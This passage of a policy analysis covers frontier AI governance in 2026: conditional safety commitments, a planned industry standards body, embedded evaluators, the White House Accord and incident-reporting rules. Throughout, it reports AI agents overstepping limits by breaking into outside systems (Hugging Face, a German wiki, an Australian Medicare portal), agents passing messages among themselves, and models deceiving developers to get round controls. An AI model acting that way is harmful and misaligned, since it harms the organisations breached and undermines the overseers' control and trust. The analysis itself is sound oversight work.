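The study's main weakness is its reliance on language models for the coding. Claude models also did all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, settled the disputes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates on the sample were similar to Zhu's, however, at 52% and 55% compared with 58%. Anthropic also makes the models that judged its own policy, which is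 a little awkward, although the results were not favourable to the company.

Some changes may be missing from a changelog by accident, because the people who wrote it described the changes they had in mind and missed the rest. This would explain some of the omissions, but not by itself why companies leave out changes that weaken a promise more often than changes that strengthen one.

### Two companies and one mistake

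Competitor clauses depend on companies judging each other correctly, and silent revisions make this harder. Suppose developers A and B both rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10. Each has a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it lower its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as it stays 1 point above its estimate of the other's level. B always judges A correctly, but A always rates B's safeguards 3 points too low, perhaps because it has misread B's latest framework. Both companies lower their safeguards as far as their clauses allow.

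| Round | What A thinks B's level is | A's new level | B's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Neither company has knowingly broken its policy, and B has made no mistakes. B is responding to a rival whose safeguards really are getting weaker.

If each company keeps a margin m above the other and A's mistake has size e, A moves to B's level minus e plus m, and B then moves to A's new level plus m. B's safeguards therefore change by 2m − e each round, so they fall whenever A's mistake is more than twice the margin. Here m is 1 and e is 3, so they fall by one point a round. With a margin of 1.5, they would not fall.

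OpenAI's framework requires it to stay "more protective" than the rival but sets no minimum margin. If the margin is tiny, even a small mistake about the rival's safeguards is enough to start a decline in standards. The requirement to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously makes such mistakes less likely. Publicly acknowledging a change also helps, especially if the company does so beforehand. Suppose company A wrongly believed that company B had weakened its safeguards, and announced that it would therefore lower its own from level 8 to level 6. B could show that its safeguards were still at 8, and A would have no grounds for the change. The framework does not clearly require OpenAI to give this warning in advance.

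A clause like Anthropic's can fail if one company misjudges its lead. Suppose company A is nine months ahead of company B and needs three months to make a strong safety argument. A believes B is only two months behind, so it concludes that its lead isn't significant and that it has no duty to delay. B knows it is behind, so it has no duty to delay either. A therefore skips the three months of safety work, though it could have done the work and still been six months ahead.

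### An honest condition or a race downwards

The best argument for conditional promises is that a company should not promise to pause alone if it won't. The condition can also work as an offer, since a company that wants an industry-wide slowdown but won't go first can at least tell its rivals what would change its mind. Anthropic says its commitments on competitors may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers prioritise safety and clearly show it.

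There is little evidence that rivals take up such offers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, but that first policy contained the firmer promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way good practice spreads. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and a promise to be careful if everyone else is careful seems less likely to attract recruits.

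Anthropic and its critics both fear that the least careful developer will set the standard. Anthropic worries that careless companies will decide how fast AI develops if it pauses, while its critics worry that those companies will decide how safe AI has to be if Anthropic stops promising to pause. Anthropic's fear is more convincing when rivals are close behind and would not slow down, but the critics' fear is more convincing when Anthropic has time to spare. Under the current policy, Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in.

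A conditional promise is probably better than a firm one that the company will amend once it becomes hard to keep, provided that the company cannot easily claim that the condition has been met. OpenAI's clause is stronger here because OpenAI must prove what its rival did before relaxing anything. Anthropic's has stronger requirements for what the company must explain and who must approve the decision. Either company could adopt the stronger parts of the other's clause without its rival's agreement.

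## What did developers try to agree after July 2026?

After July 2026 the leading developers worked on creating an industry standards body, placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and reaching a one-page accord with President Trump. By early December the standards body was still a plan, six evaluators had desks at Anthropic, and the White House had announced the Accord's first deadlines. Four industry leaders had endorsed slower development, but their companies had not publicly agreed on how much to slow down.

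### How a federal testing body became an industry project

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American body, based on the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, to test leading AI models before release. He wrote that the industry would probably have to pay for most of it, because large-scale testing needs excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times.

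Google, Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted a body with federal oversight, according to Stan. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, links the failure to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

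If this account is right, the companies asked for a supervisor and didn't get one, which makes it harder to argue that they were trying to escape oversight. But its sources are anonymous, and some of them may work for the companies it presents favorably.

Smaller developers were suspicious. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

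### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies tentatively call their project the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would:

- support third-party tests of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
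- accredit auditing firms and individual auditors

Defining the terms of the old promises could be very useful. For example, OpenAI's bug bounty excluded faults in its models, and nobody could say for certain whether this broke its 2023 commitment to the White House. An authority could settle such arguments by defining what counts as a bug bounty. Accrediting auditors would help too, because companies are now promising to hire them and the field has no accepted way to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

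The working group has discussed several people as possible chief executive, chair or scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The group had not formally approached everyone, and some may no longer be under consideration.

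Barnes and Christiano are experts, but appointing either would create a conflict of interest that the Authority would have to manage. Barnes's organisation, METR, evaluates models for the companies behind the Authority and might one day seek the Authority's accreditation. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

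The group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI already tests some frontier models, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want to add to the tests it runs. Nobody has settled how the two organisations would divide the work. If the Authority only writes standards for other testers, it will lack the main feature of Hassabis's proposal.

The new Authority's relation to the Frontier Model Forum, which already works on safety and good practice, is also unclear. The Authority would supposedly be better able to implement its standards and might take part in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one.

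Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the Authority could include them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks used to determine which models qualify. Meta would avoid the cost of an evaluation for now, but three of its competitors would decide when it has to start paying. Some people in the industry worry that developers of open models would have to meet standards they had little chance to influence.

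The biggest gap is enforcement. Stan reports that the plan's enforcement powers have not been set out, and no law would oblige a developer to join.

Almost all these details come from The Information's unnamed sources. OpenAI has confirmed only that the three companies are working together on a standards body. In September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator later said the body had launched in October, but neither the companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this.

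### Amodei's three steps

Common tests alone would not slow development. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

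He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
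3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not happen strictly in order, but the later ones depend on the first. A company won't slow down for long if it suspects that its rivals are still racing. Outsiders who see only finished models can't tell whether they are, but evaluators who see the training itself might be able to. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary standards, agreed while legislators work on a law, would work better with permanent evaluators in place.

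Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how more dangerous ones might fail. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had, but not to stop training them.

### Who agreed to what

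Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and on 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stan. OpenAI's promise to slow down was less specific than its promise on access.

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this did not commit him to any particular policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not have helped Hugging Face, where an unreleased model did most of the damage. Such a policy might protect customers, but it would do little about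 a race inside the laboratories.

Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg and President Trump rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The article also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance. Beijing had some grounds for this reading, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

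Within days, two companies had committed to the first step, four leaders had spoken favorably of the second, and the third had met hostility in both countries it depended on. The United States and China later agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start on the third step but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

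The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic is worried about leaks of its architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies. But Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. The six work separately from other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

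Agreeing on what outside reviewers could publish was harder. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the announced terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which gives Anthropic a reason not to redact embarrassing facts.

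Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, was reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face.

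The day before, METR had also asked for private interviews with staff. These matter after July because an evaluator who can talk to an engineer alone is more likely to hear about a warning that never reached managers, as happened at OpenAI, than one who reads only documents.

Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could do. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. They can both be right. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find one of its own break-ins,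 so METR's team will have to choose a few areas and depend heavily on AI to read the rest. But the team can ask why a test continued after an alert, which makes it much more useful than having no independent reviewers.

Zvi took a less generous view in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thought the commitment to evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the laboratories were protecting their intellectual property and not giving full employee-like access. The rule on architecture supports his view, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them. There seems to be no equally detailed public account of OpenAI's arrangements, so its promise is harder to judge.

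METR's team has no licensing agency to turn to, unlike the engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The team can publish its findings, which may embarrass Anthropic into fixing a problem, but it cannot stop a training run.

### What the White House Accord says

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

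The Accord first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four layers of "controls and audits". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the list almost in full.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last clause responds most clearly to the July incident. Unlike the 2023 White House commitments, it covers models that a company never means to release. It also specifies a result as well as a procedure, so a company whose agents carried out another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would plainly have failed. Before such a failure, though, there is little to check, because the only standard for the controls is that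 they should be "robust".

Under the Accord's second layer, each company should "empower" an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The Accord leaves each company to decide whether this team can stop a test or a training run over a manager's objection. In June, OpenAI's own staff looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue.

The third layer is an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intended, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as designed. Outside certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord also doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor.

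In the fourth layer, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. This could matter a good deal, because a committee that hears directly from an auditor does not depend on managers to pass on bad news. But its members would see only what the auditors thought worth reporting.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. This may be the most important sentence in the Accord, because the four layers require each company to have controls, while the meetings could produce common rules about what those controls have to do. The meetings could also create antitrust problems for the companies.

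AI Central counted 308 words in the document and complained that it uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The last paragraph is somewhat firmer. It says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that whatever the law requires, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A reader could fairly call the Accord a commitment to do four things, with each company deciding how and when.

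### What they had asked for and what they signed

| Company | What its leaders had asked for | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, common standards and limits on the pace of progress | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no promise of lasting access and no limit on pace |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety requirements, embedded evaluators and a standards body | Voluntary duties and regular meetings about standards |
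| Google | A US organisation to test the most powerful models before release | Assessments by an auditor that each company chooses |
| xAI | A slower pace, perhaps by holding back new capabilities | Nothing about pace or release |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown | No slowdown, but outside audits and board oversight |
| Nvidia | Laboratories accountable for damage their agents cause | No rule on liability, but outside audits and board oversight |

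AI Central argued that the Accord committed the signatories to less than any of them had publicly demanded. This is fair for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been asking for more than voluntary promises since at least June, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* addressed the problem of governments that act too slowly for AI. But Meta and Nvidia had spent September resisting new rules, and they accepted outside audits they had not asked for. The text appears to be where six quite different positions overlapped.

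The newsletter also claimed that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, the Accord changed nothing. It suggested that the six signed because, if Congress copies the Accord into law, smaller developers will have to pay to meet rules that the six wrote and already follow. That motive is possible, but the claim that they already had all four layers is doubtful. SaferAI's 2025 study found that seven of twelve published safety frameworks had nothing on internal auditors, and two months after the signing the companies were still promising to hire external auditors.

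The Accord gave government a smaller role than earlier plans did. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent move in the other direction. Officials test nothing under its four layers. Five days after the signing, Trump created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

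### The December deadlines

On 3 December officials met representatives of all six companies, and the White House announced the first dates. CNA (2026) quotes its statement:

| Date | What the companies will do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of other systems | "agreed to" |
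| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

The wording is weakest on the board committee, because a company whose committee first meets in March could say it had aimed for January. The promise to hire an auditor is much harder to evade.

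The auditors are scheduled to start a month before the standards they will presumably use are due. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards. Otherwise, a company might choose its auditor first and then design standards it knows the auditor will accept. The statement also refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company could set its own minimum. Six separate sets of standards would not be a shared standard unless the companies used their regular meetings to bring them closer together.

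### Who is outside

| Arrangement | Companies inside | Companies outside |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | No known promise from Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta and many open-weight developers, at least at first |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral and all Chinese developers |
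| Paris Call | Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and others | Google, Meta |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. Microsoft's absence from the Accord is odd, because it helped found the Frontier Model Forum and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. There is no public explanation of why neither company signed.

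The Paris Call partly makes up for the Accord's narrow membership. Its signatories include Cohere, whose chief executive had complained about the American "cartel" two months earlier, and Mistral, the leading French developer. BetaKit reported that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and to shut down systems when something goes badly wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, so no single document covers all the leading Western developers.

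Chinese developers are missing from both the Accord and the plans for the Authority. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes Chinese state media as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Their absence does little harm to rules about containment, since an American company has good reason to seal its test machines whatever China does. But it would be a serious problem for a slowdown that lasted long enough for Chinese companies to catch up.

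Open-weight models are a problem even when their developers sign the Accord. A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it and can change or withdraw it, but it loses these abilities once anyone can download the model. A company could carry out the Accord's controls faithfully during training and then lose most of them on release. The Accord does not mention this difference in any of its four layers.

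### Was a weak text worth signing?

The Accord does badly on two of the three tests for a working agreement. Outsiders could check almost nothing in the September text, and the December dates improve this only a little because no clause gives the public a right to read the audits. A company that does not comply faces no consequences except bad publicity and any action the president might take over a promise he called "morally binding".

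The Accord does much better on membership. The six companies include every American laboratory whose behaviour is likely to influence the others, and two of them had opposed a slowdown. Those two probably signed because the Accord does not include one. A version with limits on pace would have dealt with the harder problem, but Zuckerberg and Huang would have had good reason not to sign, and the others would then have had less reason to comply.

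The best argument for the Accord is that even a weak agreement gives companies somewhere to meet and something to add to. The Accord had no dates in September, but 65 days later it had four dated milestones. The Seoul commitments also suggest that a deadline can work without a penalty, because six companies published their safety frameworks in the month it fell. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that all the major American laboratories had accepted audits and reviews, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation, but warned that other questions remained unanswered.

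The Seoul commitments required a document, which companies can easily produce. The Accord's deadlines are also for things that are easy to produce: a team, a contract, a written standard and a meeting. Responsible Care took about 16 years to move from self-assessment to compulsory outside certification, and even then certification did not measurably reduce its members' pollution. If the Accord follows the same course, the companies will meet every deadline without containing their models any better.

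A weak agreement can also do harm if it persuades legislators that they have nothing left to do. So far that has not happened. In November Amodei, whose company had signed the Accord, said it had encouraged steps like his own across the industry. In the same essay he proposed a law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

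Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November, and many of them promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The White House announced the Accord's dates on 3 December. The election may have made the companies keener to show results before the new Congress could write rules for them, but the timing is the only evidence of this.

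## Who is told when something goes wrong?

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its developer mostly decides for itself whom to tell and when. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Parliament was asking because an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal in June, and the company did not tell the government until September.

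### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that reports a failure takes the blame for it, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit because they learn what to guard against. The rivals do not have to report anything in return.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and getting caught hiding it would cost $40 million. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If legal protection for prompt reporting halved the cost of disclosure, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. Doubling the cost of getting caught would have the same effect.

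The chance of getting caught can be very small. Most of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of a near miss, in which an agent tries to get into a system and fails. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because other companies running similar systems need to know about the behaviour before it succeeds.

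OpenAI has already been accused of concealing an incident. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site in an earlier incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

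Developers often mean different things when they say they favour "reporting". The Frontier Model Forum separated three of these meanings in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published on 12 May 2026.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn from each other and prevent harm | Let authorities see what is going wrong | Contain the damage and recover |
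| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, by a set deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Usually a company tells an authority | The company's own teams work with affected parties and outside help |

The Forum's main worry is that mandatory reporting to regulators will discourage companies from sharing information with each other. Companies share information because they trust each other to keep it confidential. They would tell their rivals less if disclosing a weakness to them also created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum therefore wants formal reports only for events above a clear threshold, and voluntary sharing for warning signs and near misses. It also wants the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions.

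A very broad reporting duty could swamp an authority. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. But the events at OpenAI in May and June were mostly the kind of warning sign that the Forum would leave to voluntary channels, and a company that had not recognised their importance would probably not have reported them voluntarily.

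Affected parties also have an uncertain place in this scheme. They appear under incident response, which the developer leads, so victims may have to rely on the company that harmed them to decide when to notify them.

### What six rivals tell each other

The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Six companies have taken part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what they can share:

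- weaknesses in models, such as a new way to get round their safeguards
- threats, such as someone trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, weapons development and a model's ability to act on its own

A company may use what it learns only for safety and security. If a rival warns it about a jailbreak, for example, it could test its own models against that jailbreak or train a model to resist it. The Forum has also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

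For now, only the six members see the material, which leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers. The Forum says it wants to add other frontier companies and is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

The Forum published a progress update on 16 February 2026. In its May brief, it called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. But the brief gives no examples and omits the number of warnings the companies exchanged. The companies are willing to talk partly because the exchanges are secret, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings, and how many led to a fix, without revealing their contents.

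The agreement appears broad enough to cover what happened at OpenAI, because it includes cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI could have used it in June to warn the other five that its agents were passing messages to each other. There is no public sign that it did, and some of its own managers had not heard about the messages. The agreement is voluntary, and at a workshop on 14 May the Frontier Model Forum said that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

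### The SAFE draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched after the Hugging Face attack, wanted firmer duties. On 4 August it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would therefore have to report an incident even if its model mistook a real system for a simulation,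 as happened in one of the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

A member would then have several deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
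| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit. Members would also preserve the instructions given to the agent, a record of its actions, and the credentials it used. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples, such as blocking all outgoing connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. Both are relevant to the summer's incidents.

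The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single supplier or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. Government agencies could take part only as observers. This independence would need some protection, because Nvidia helped write the draft and is expected to buy Hugging Face, another drafter. On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, which should make it less dependent on Nvidia.

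The draft has no formal legal protection for companies that report. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged information about attackers, but telling others that your own system was the attacker is different. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) still listed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies that would have the most to disclose, as outside the alliance. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, accepted that some members would ask whether sharing with rivals was in their interest.

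SAFE seems to have stalled. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a request for comments when the alliance moved in September, and there doesn't seem to be a final version. The alliance itself has carried on. On 1 December Nvidia released tools for testing the risks of models, built with Microsoft and other members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Companies can benefit from such tools without admitting a mistake.

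### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

The clearest test of voluntary disclosure was an incident in Australia. On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model, working on a task about public medical spending, got into non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and admitted, "Our response here was not good enough."

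OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the breach. The company had found out about the breach sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell anyone in the government. Even if a rule had required OpenAI to report the breach as soon as it found out, the government would not have known for at least six weeks.

Kwon gave two reasons for the second delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical contact (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both reasons are believable, but OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before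 the email (Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

Still, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through 50 petabytes of data.

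OpenAI also became faster at reporting incidents. By October it was monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet, and it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The alarm and the public anger over Medicare probably both contributed to that speed.

Kwon's lesson was that a company should notify people even when it knows only part of what happened. This conflicts somewhat with the Forum's advice in May to set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. SAFE's staged deadlines would avoid most of the conflict, because a company could give a short warning within days and explain the causes later. Under SAFE, OpenAI's first confidential report would have been due by 4 September even if it had discovered the breach on the last day of August. But OpenAI was not a member, and SAFE was only a draft.

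### What the law required

The main AI laws require companies to report some incidents but set a high threshold. The table gives the California and European rules as first adopted and the New York rules as amended.

| Rule | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery |
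| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
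| EU code of practice | The same authorities | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, SB 53 also requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Medicare breach almost certainly fell below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also trigger a report, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Nothing published about the Medicare agent suggests that it met this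 test. New York's law was not yet in force and would probably have had the same gap.

The European code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to requiring a report. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives a company five days to report one after learning that its model was involved. But someone would have to decide that access to general health statistics was serious. The European rules also mainly cover models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released this one anywhere.

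Australia's existing data-breach law would not have helped much either. It covers personal information, and it requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a breach. In this case that organisation was the victim, which didn't know about the breach.

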